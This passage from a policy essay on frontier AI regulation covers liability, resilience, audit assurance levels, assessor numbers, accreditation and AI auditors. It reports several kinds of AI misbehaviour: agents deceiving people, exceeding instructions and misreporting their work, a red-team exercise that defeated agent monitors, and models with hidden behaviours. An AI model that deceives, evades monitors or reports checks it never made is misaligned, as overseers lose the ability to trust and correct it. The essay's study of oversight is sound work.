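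Exemptions also don't address another kind of capture, in which officials come to depend on the companies they regulate. An AI regulator could easily rely on developers' engineers as the FAA relied on Boeing's. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) argues that licensing does not have to lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation supports both sides, since flying became extremely safe despite the FAA's reliance on Boeing.

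Anthropic might gain from the rules, which is a reason to read its proposals carefully but does not show that they are wrong. Noah (2026), for example, thinks in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

### When a weak audit does harm

A bad test may be worse than no test if people trust it. Surgeons might have examined PIP's breast implants more closely if TÜV Rheinland had not certified the company's quality system. A bank might likewise give an AI model access to more of its systems because the model had been approved.

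The decision rule can include this effect. Suppose a test catches 5% of bad models, and approval leads people to take risks that increase the damage from each one it misses by 10%. Total expected damage is then 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times what it would have been without the test, so the test makes things worse even if it is free. If a test catches half of bad models, the damage from each one it misses would have to more than double for the test to do net harm.

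The risk of false comfort is mainly an argument against weak tests. People are not necessarily more careful without an audit, because they may believe the developer, whose system card can be at least as reassuring. An auditor can also reduce the risk by stating clearly what it could not check, as METR did, although many customers will notice only that the model passed.

### Paying for harm afterwards

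People who put liability first would let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm it causes. Courts would then judge harm that had happened, and officials would not need to predict it. Developers know the most about their models, and the prospect of paying would give them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had listed. Useful models would reach people without delay. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that a voluntary assessor might never see.

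If a developer had to pay the full $100 billion in the starting example, its calculation would match society's, and it would test when more than 1 in 100 models was bad. But a small developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid $100 billion, and no developer could pay $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help cover what the developer couldn't pay, but only up to the policy's limit. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them. If they succeed only one time in five, the developer's expected bill falls by 80%.

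Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that developers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers liability vital but insufficient. Keeping liability would also reduce the danger that developers take false comfort from passing a weak audit, because they would still have a reason to look for what the auditor had missed.

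### Preparing society for failures

A different approach is to limit the damage that bad releases cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They think AI could transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. In their view, existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

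Resilience can include faster repair of software, better fraud checks at banks, and screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. These defences protect people from any model, including one that a regulator approved by mistake or never saw. They also address a weakness of testing that Narayanan and Kapoor described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Testers cannot foresee every condition in which people will use a system. Their example was a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

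Resilience reduces L in the decision rule. If better defences halved the loss in the starting example to $50 billion, testing would be worth its cost only if more than 1 in 50 models were bad. Spending on resilience can therefore reduce the need for approval.

However, if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to build defences. A hospital may need years to replace vulnerable software that a criminal with a new model may be able to attack in an afternoon. This is an argument for combining delay with resilience. For example, a developer can give a model with strong hacking abilities to defenders first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the model.

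### What a release gate misses

A rule that applies only at release does not cover models that a company uses internally. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and unreleased Claude models found the new attack on lattice cryptography. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A strict release rule could make this problem worse by encouraging developers to keep their best models to themselves and profit from the research those models do.

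Internal use also matters because models may be helping to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. That has not happened, but in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Amodei's plan addresses this risk much better than a release gate because it covers training and internal use. Decisions to block training would still depend on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but assessors could at least check whether the developer's security and monitoring were ready for it.

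Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, present almost the opposite problem. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two of Apple's desktop computers, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. The developer of such a model cannot fix its safeguards after release or prevent users from removing them. The case for requiring proof of safety before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models. A fair test would include assessors' best attempts to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful work, though even that could not cover every version people might make later. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, a benefit that an approval requirement could easily destroy.

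Developers abroad are the hardest to regulate. A country can set conditions for selling a model within its borders, as the EU does for American companies, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere. Delays at home may also help foreign rivals catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait that delayed the next model by the full 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model, but waits for several models in a row could add up.

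Amodei proposes tightening controls on exports to China while seeking a safety agreement with it. Parekh describes how Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that such controls restrict, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year. Export controls might preserve enough of a lead for American developers to delay releases, but they would not make Chinese developers test their models. For that, China's own regulators would have to require testing, or the two countries would need an agreement that each could verify the other was following.

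## What capacity would adequate checking need?

Under Amodei's plan, outside assessors would test models during training and before release. With too few assessors, developers would either wait months or get a shallow check. The number of assessors a country needs depends on how confident it wants to be in the results and how often it requires assessments to be repeated.

### Four levels of assurance

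Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much an auditor takes on trust. For example, during the eleven months when its biology classifiers were not running on some contractor platforms, Anthropic might sincerely have claimed that they screened every conversation.

At level 1, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one AI system. It can send requests to several versions of the model, switch the safety classifiers on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. It can find out whether the classifiers work on the versions it receives, but it has to take the developer's word that they run everywhere else. After three weeks of testing, it might report that it found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and count METR's 2025 review of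 Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples.

A level 2 audit takes months and covers the company as well as the model. Auditors see some of the model's internal activity, sample the training and testing logs, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the developer's tests. They also check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They could report that staff followed the release rules for a particular model. But they assume their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would find the classifier gap only if they happened to sample the contractor platforms.

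Level 3 auditors stay for years. They can examine any model, record or decision, and they watch training runs and releases as they happen, so they would probably find the gap. They could also state that the developer had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Their conclusions still depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended and at least one auditor being honest and competent.

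At level 4, auditors assume the developer may have falsified its logs or tampered with its computers. Several independent teams inspect the chips as well as the records, visit without notice, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden work. This level is for parties that trust each other very little, such as the United States and China checking an agreement on AI. A completely new method of evasion could still go undetected.

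| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and they assumed that large investments would begin soon when they gave dates for levels 3 and 4.

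### The missing research

Auditors at the higher levels need to know that they have seen everything important, which is much harder than checking what they have seen. One approach is to account for all of a developer's computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, and its records explain 97% of their use over 90 days. The unexplained 3% equals 3,000 chips running for 90 days, or about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is almost enough to train a model that would meet the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would let a developer show how it had used its chips, but the methods need far too much computation to be used on frontier models.

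Developers also have secrets to protect. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way for a developer to prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, can run an auditor's questions on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using an enclave this way, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

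The remaining gap is in detecting changes. Auditors may be able to recognise a model from its replies and notice if the developer has altered its weights, but nobody knows how reliable this is. Few researchers have studied whether auditors could detect a change to the classifiers or instructions around a model. Brundage and colleagues also want independent teams to attack all these tools before anyone relies on them.

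Developers could try level 3 sooner with simpler methods, such as auditors who work inside the company and rewards for whistleblowers. These methods deserve priority because they could catch ordinary mistakes, like the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, without new cryptography.

### How many teams?

METR took nine weeks to review one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In the autumn of 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) points out. If every release needed a nine-week review, the average number of teams at work would be

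releases per week × weeks per review = 4/7 × 9 ≈ 5.1

One developer would therefore keep about five teams busy.

This estimate assumes that each team does one review at a time and that Google keeps up its autumn pace. It may not, since Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had taken 106 days to release four of its smaller Flash models. If the seven weeks started with the first release, they covered only three intervals between models, and the estimate is just under four teams.

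Nine weeks may overestimate the staff time a typical review needs, because METR's staff may not have worked on this one full time. It may also be an underestimate, because METR looked at only one of the four kinds of risk in Anthropic's report and wrote that it would have asked for much more information if months of public use had not already reassured it.

| What assessors check | Reviews per year | Weeks of work per review | Teams busy |
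|---|---|---|---|
| Every release at the autumn pace | 30 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Every release at four per 106 days | 14 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Every release at the autumn pace, as quickly as METR's sabotage review | 30 | 4 | 2.3 |
| One release in four at the autumn pace | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |
| The company twice a year, for one kind of risk | 2 | 9 | 0.3 |
| The company twice a year, for four kinds of risk | 2 | 36 | 1.4 |

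Checking all four kinds of risk at every release would occupy about 21 teams. A full review of the company twice a year would need fewer than two, if reviewing the whole company takes no longer than reviewing one model. That assumption is optimistic, but the difference is so large that company reviews would still need fewer teams even if they took much longer.

More teams would not make any single review faster. At its autumn pace, Google would release about five newer models during a nine-week review. But METR's findings were useful before it published them. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days, a draft after 39 and final versions after 52, and published after 63. A rule could require developers to wait for the list of disagreements before releasing a model, and allow the full report to come later.

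#### Periodic reviews and major changes

METR has come to prefer periodic reviews, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Periodic reviews also cover models a company uses only internally. But if Google kept up its autumn pace, it would release about 15 models between reviews six months apart. The reviews would also be slightly out of date from the start. Mowshowitz noted, for example, that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July.

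Reviewing major changes as they happen would fill some of the gap, provided that "major" could be defined. A small gain on a general index would not be enough reason to skip a review. Gemini 4 Neon scored only one point higher than Google's previous model on Artificial Analysis's general index, but it finished tasks about 40% faster, which could matter to someone running thousands of attacks. The index also does not measure changes to safeguards.

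Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine management and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents when they occur, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously for changes. This seems the most sensible use of scarce assessors, although the tools for continuous monitoring are still immature.

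### People, money and computing power

BSI, Britain's national standards body, counts hundreds of firms selling AI assurance in the UK, but says that AI developers themselves provide many of the services and that qualified auditors are scarce. Few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers.

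If each team has four people and four developers all release models at Google's autumn pace, checking every release for one kind of risk would take about 80 people, which is most of the technical staff that Britain's institute says it has. Full reviews of the same four developers twice a year would take about 22 people.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the extra income. They also want large accounting or testing firms to hire specialists as subcontractors, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. Subcontracting would fill gaps in an assessor's expertise, but it could split the evidence among groups that do not talk to each other, as happened at the FAA.

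Money is a smaller problem for large developers than for public bodies. Level 1 audits of 30 releases a year would cost $9 million to $18 million, about as much as CAISSI's entire budget or more. These estimates may be low, because the model access that METR used in six days at OpenAI would alone use most or all of the budget for a level 1 audit.

Testing agents takes a lot of computing power. Artificial Analysis found that an average coding task cost $6.86 with Gemini 4 Neon and $15.47 with Claude Fable 5.2. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure to get an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate. At these prices, the runs would cost about $206,000 with Neon and $464,000 with Fable. Developers can give assessors free access, but they can also withdraw it. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, has supported making more computing power available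 to researchers, and a public fund could do the same for assessors.

### Access without leaks

An assessor who can read a developer's weights, training data or security plans could leak them, and one who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. Other industries manage similar risks, for example by having a separate "clean team" examine companies' confidential data in an isolated digital room before a merger. AI assessors could similarly work at the developer's offices or on laptops the developer monitors. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them.

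Access of this kind can reveal things that documents would not. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour, and the work led to two findings that would not have been possible from outside. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless thought that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors can read a model's reasoning and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes.

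### Standards and accreditation

Assessors have no shared technical standards, so two competent assessors may examine the same model and produce results that nobody can compare. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has begun to address this with a standard called AEF-1. It covers matters such as the assessor's identity, conflicts of interest, access and freedom to publish, but does not set how safe a model should be. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted, detailed criteria for judging whether a model is safe enough.

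Detailed audit criteria could quickly become outdated in a field where tests saturate within months, while vague criteria would let developers look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standards that fix the goals of an audit but let the methods change, as in financial auditing. For example, a standard might require auditors to test a model's full ability but not specify which benchmark to use.

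Accreditation has advanced further in neighbouring fields. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. The audit firm Sensiba says the first American accreditation for this kind of certification came in September 2024. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that a government-backed foundation in Singapore planned to start accrediting firms that test AI in areas such as health care and hiring.

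These schemes could train many people in the routines of auditing, but a certificate for a management system is weak evidence that a product is safe, as PIP's breast implants showed.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate accreditation for frontier auditors. A basic level would cover AI, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity and alignment. An accreditor could also give candidates models with planted faults, like those in AuditBench, and see which ones they find. That would measure skill more directly than an exam, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

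### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model's safeguards often means asking it for something its terms of use forbid. A researcher who does this without an agreement may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Auditors with an agreement worry instead about the losses an honest report could cause. If a report knocked 1% off the value of a $100 billion company, shareholders would lose $1 billion, more than 1,600 times the fee for a $600,000 audit. Some auditors would reasonably avoid the riskiest developers, which most need checking.

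A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose one that would protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers would have to act in good faith, disclose their findings responsibly, and not steal or misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this protection in their own terms today, as many software companies do for people who report security flaws.

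Protecting auditors from liability can also make them careless. If neither the developer nor the auditor were liable for a danger the audit missed, victims would have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow accepted good practice, but courts will struggle to apply that condition until such practice exists.

### A standing investigator

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only on OpenAI's terms. The National Transportation Safety Board is a better model. It can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, and it decides for itself what to examine. It brings manufacturers into its investigations for their technical knowledge but writes the conclusions itself. American law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from it.

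An AI version would need the power to preserve evidence immediately. It could let a developer lock away a dangerous model, as OpenAI did after the attack, but require the developer to keep a working copy that investigators could run under tight security. It would also need the right to search the training data, which was outside METR's agreed scope.

A body that investigates serious AI incidents would not need to be large. Suppose it investigated ten a year, each taking a team of five people three months. That would occupy 2.5 teams full-time, or about 13 investigators plus support staff. The body would need a clear rule for choosing cases, since METR's report on four companies documented 44 incidents, most of which would not justify three months' work. It could still collect short reports on the rest, since near misses in aviation often give warning of later accidents.

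An investigator learns from failures after they happen, so it cannot replace checks before release. It could improve those checks by showing which ones missed the problem.

### Can AI do the auditing?

AI tools already run tests, search transcripts and question other models. METR has released Hawk, software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. METR's four-company review found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. Auditing involves both kinds of work, so an agent may be excellent at rerunning 500 tests but poor at noticing that a developer has left out the most important one.

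In AuditBench, an AI investigator using the best tool found a model's hidden behaviour in 58% of runs, with ten guesses allowed. If the runs were independent, three runs would all miss it only 7% of the time (0.42³). But an agent that overlooks something once will probably overlook it again, just as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs. At OpenAI, METR's staff had to catch errors made by the AI agents that read transcripts for them. METR has also found that agents routinely deceive people or exceed their instructions in order to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. An AI auditor might likewise report a check it never made.

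An AI model may share the blind spots of the model it examines, especially if it is a copy, and might even favour that model. A rival developer's model is less likely to share them, but using it could mean sending one company's secrets to another. An assessor can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be weaker than the one it examines.

Assessors can measure some of these weaknesses. They can plant known faults in the evidence and count how many the tool finds, or they can compare two tools. Suppose one tool correctly flags 40 suspicious transcripts, another correctly flags 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second tool found half of the transcripts that the first found. If the tools are independent, the second presumably found half of all the suspicious transcripts, so there are about 60. Together the tools found 50, which leaves about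 10 undetected. If the tools share blind spots, they missed more than 10.

Much of the delay would remain even with perfect tools. METR's review took 63 days, 44 of them after it had sent Anthropic its list of disagreements, and those 44 days included time for drafting, discussion and clearance. AI could cut the cost of testing considerably, and it makes continuous monitoring more practical, but people still need to read the evidence too.

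### Public, private or mixed?

Governments can compel access, and they don't depend on developers as clients. They can also handle secrets about weapons that no private firm should hold. Britain's institute has shown that a government can attract people who understand frontier models. But most governments pay far less than AI companies and adapt slowly. Relying on a single public tester would also mean that checking could stop if that tester failed, as CAISSI's silence since mid-2026 suggests.

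Private assessors can pay more and change their methods faster, and several of them can try different approaches. Customers and insurers may create demand without waiting for a law, as The Decoder reported when AVERI launched. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* values the global testing, inspection and certification industry at more than $400 billion, which shows that private checking can grow large. But that industry's customers mostly want testing so they can sell a product, and some AI developers sell little or nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, may never need to reassure a corporate buyer. Private assessors also can't audit a company without its consent.

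The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, test its claims by their own methods, or add expertise and staff the developer lacks. The forum says outside assessment can complement internal safety work but does not replace it, and that developers should choose the timing and depth to suit the model and the risk. It thinks a limited check may be enough for models far below any dangerous threshold.

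The forum is right that internal teams know their systems best, and it describes the cost of repeating tests fairly. Concentrating on models near a threshold would also save scarce assessors' time. But a developer that controls when checks happen can avoid one when it most needs it, and it also decides how far its model is from the threshold. Adding outside staff to a developer's own tests may improve them considerably, but it gives the public little assurance because the outsiders are helping to make the safety claim.

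Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. Governments would set minimum requirements, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would also combine public and private roles, with more public control over who audits whom. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) lists related efforts in Britain and Singapore, and in Virginia, where lawmakers are studying how independent verification organisations could work credibly.

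A mixed system makes the best use of the few people available, because a public body can supply the legal power that private assessors lack without employing all the assessors itself. It can still fail, as financial auditing did at Enron, if the government supervises the auditors weakly and lets developers choose them. It could also waste capacity if California, New York and the EU each demanded a separate audit of the same model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint members of the supervising body's board, so that more than one country might accept its standards.
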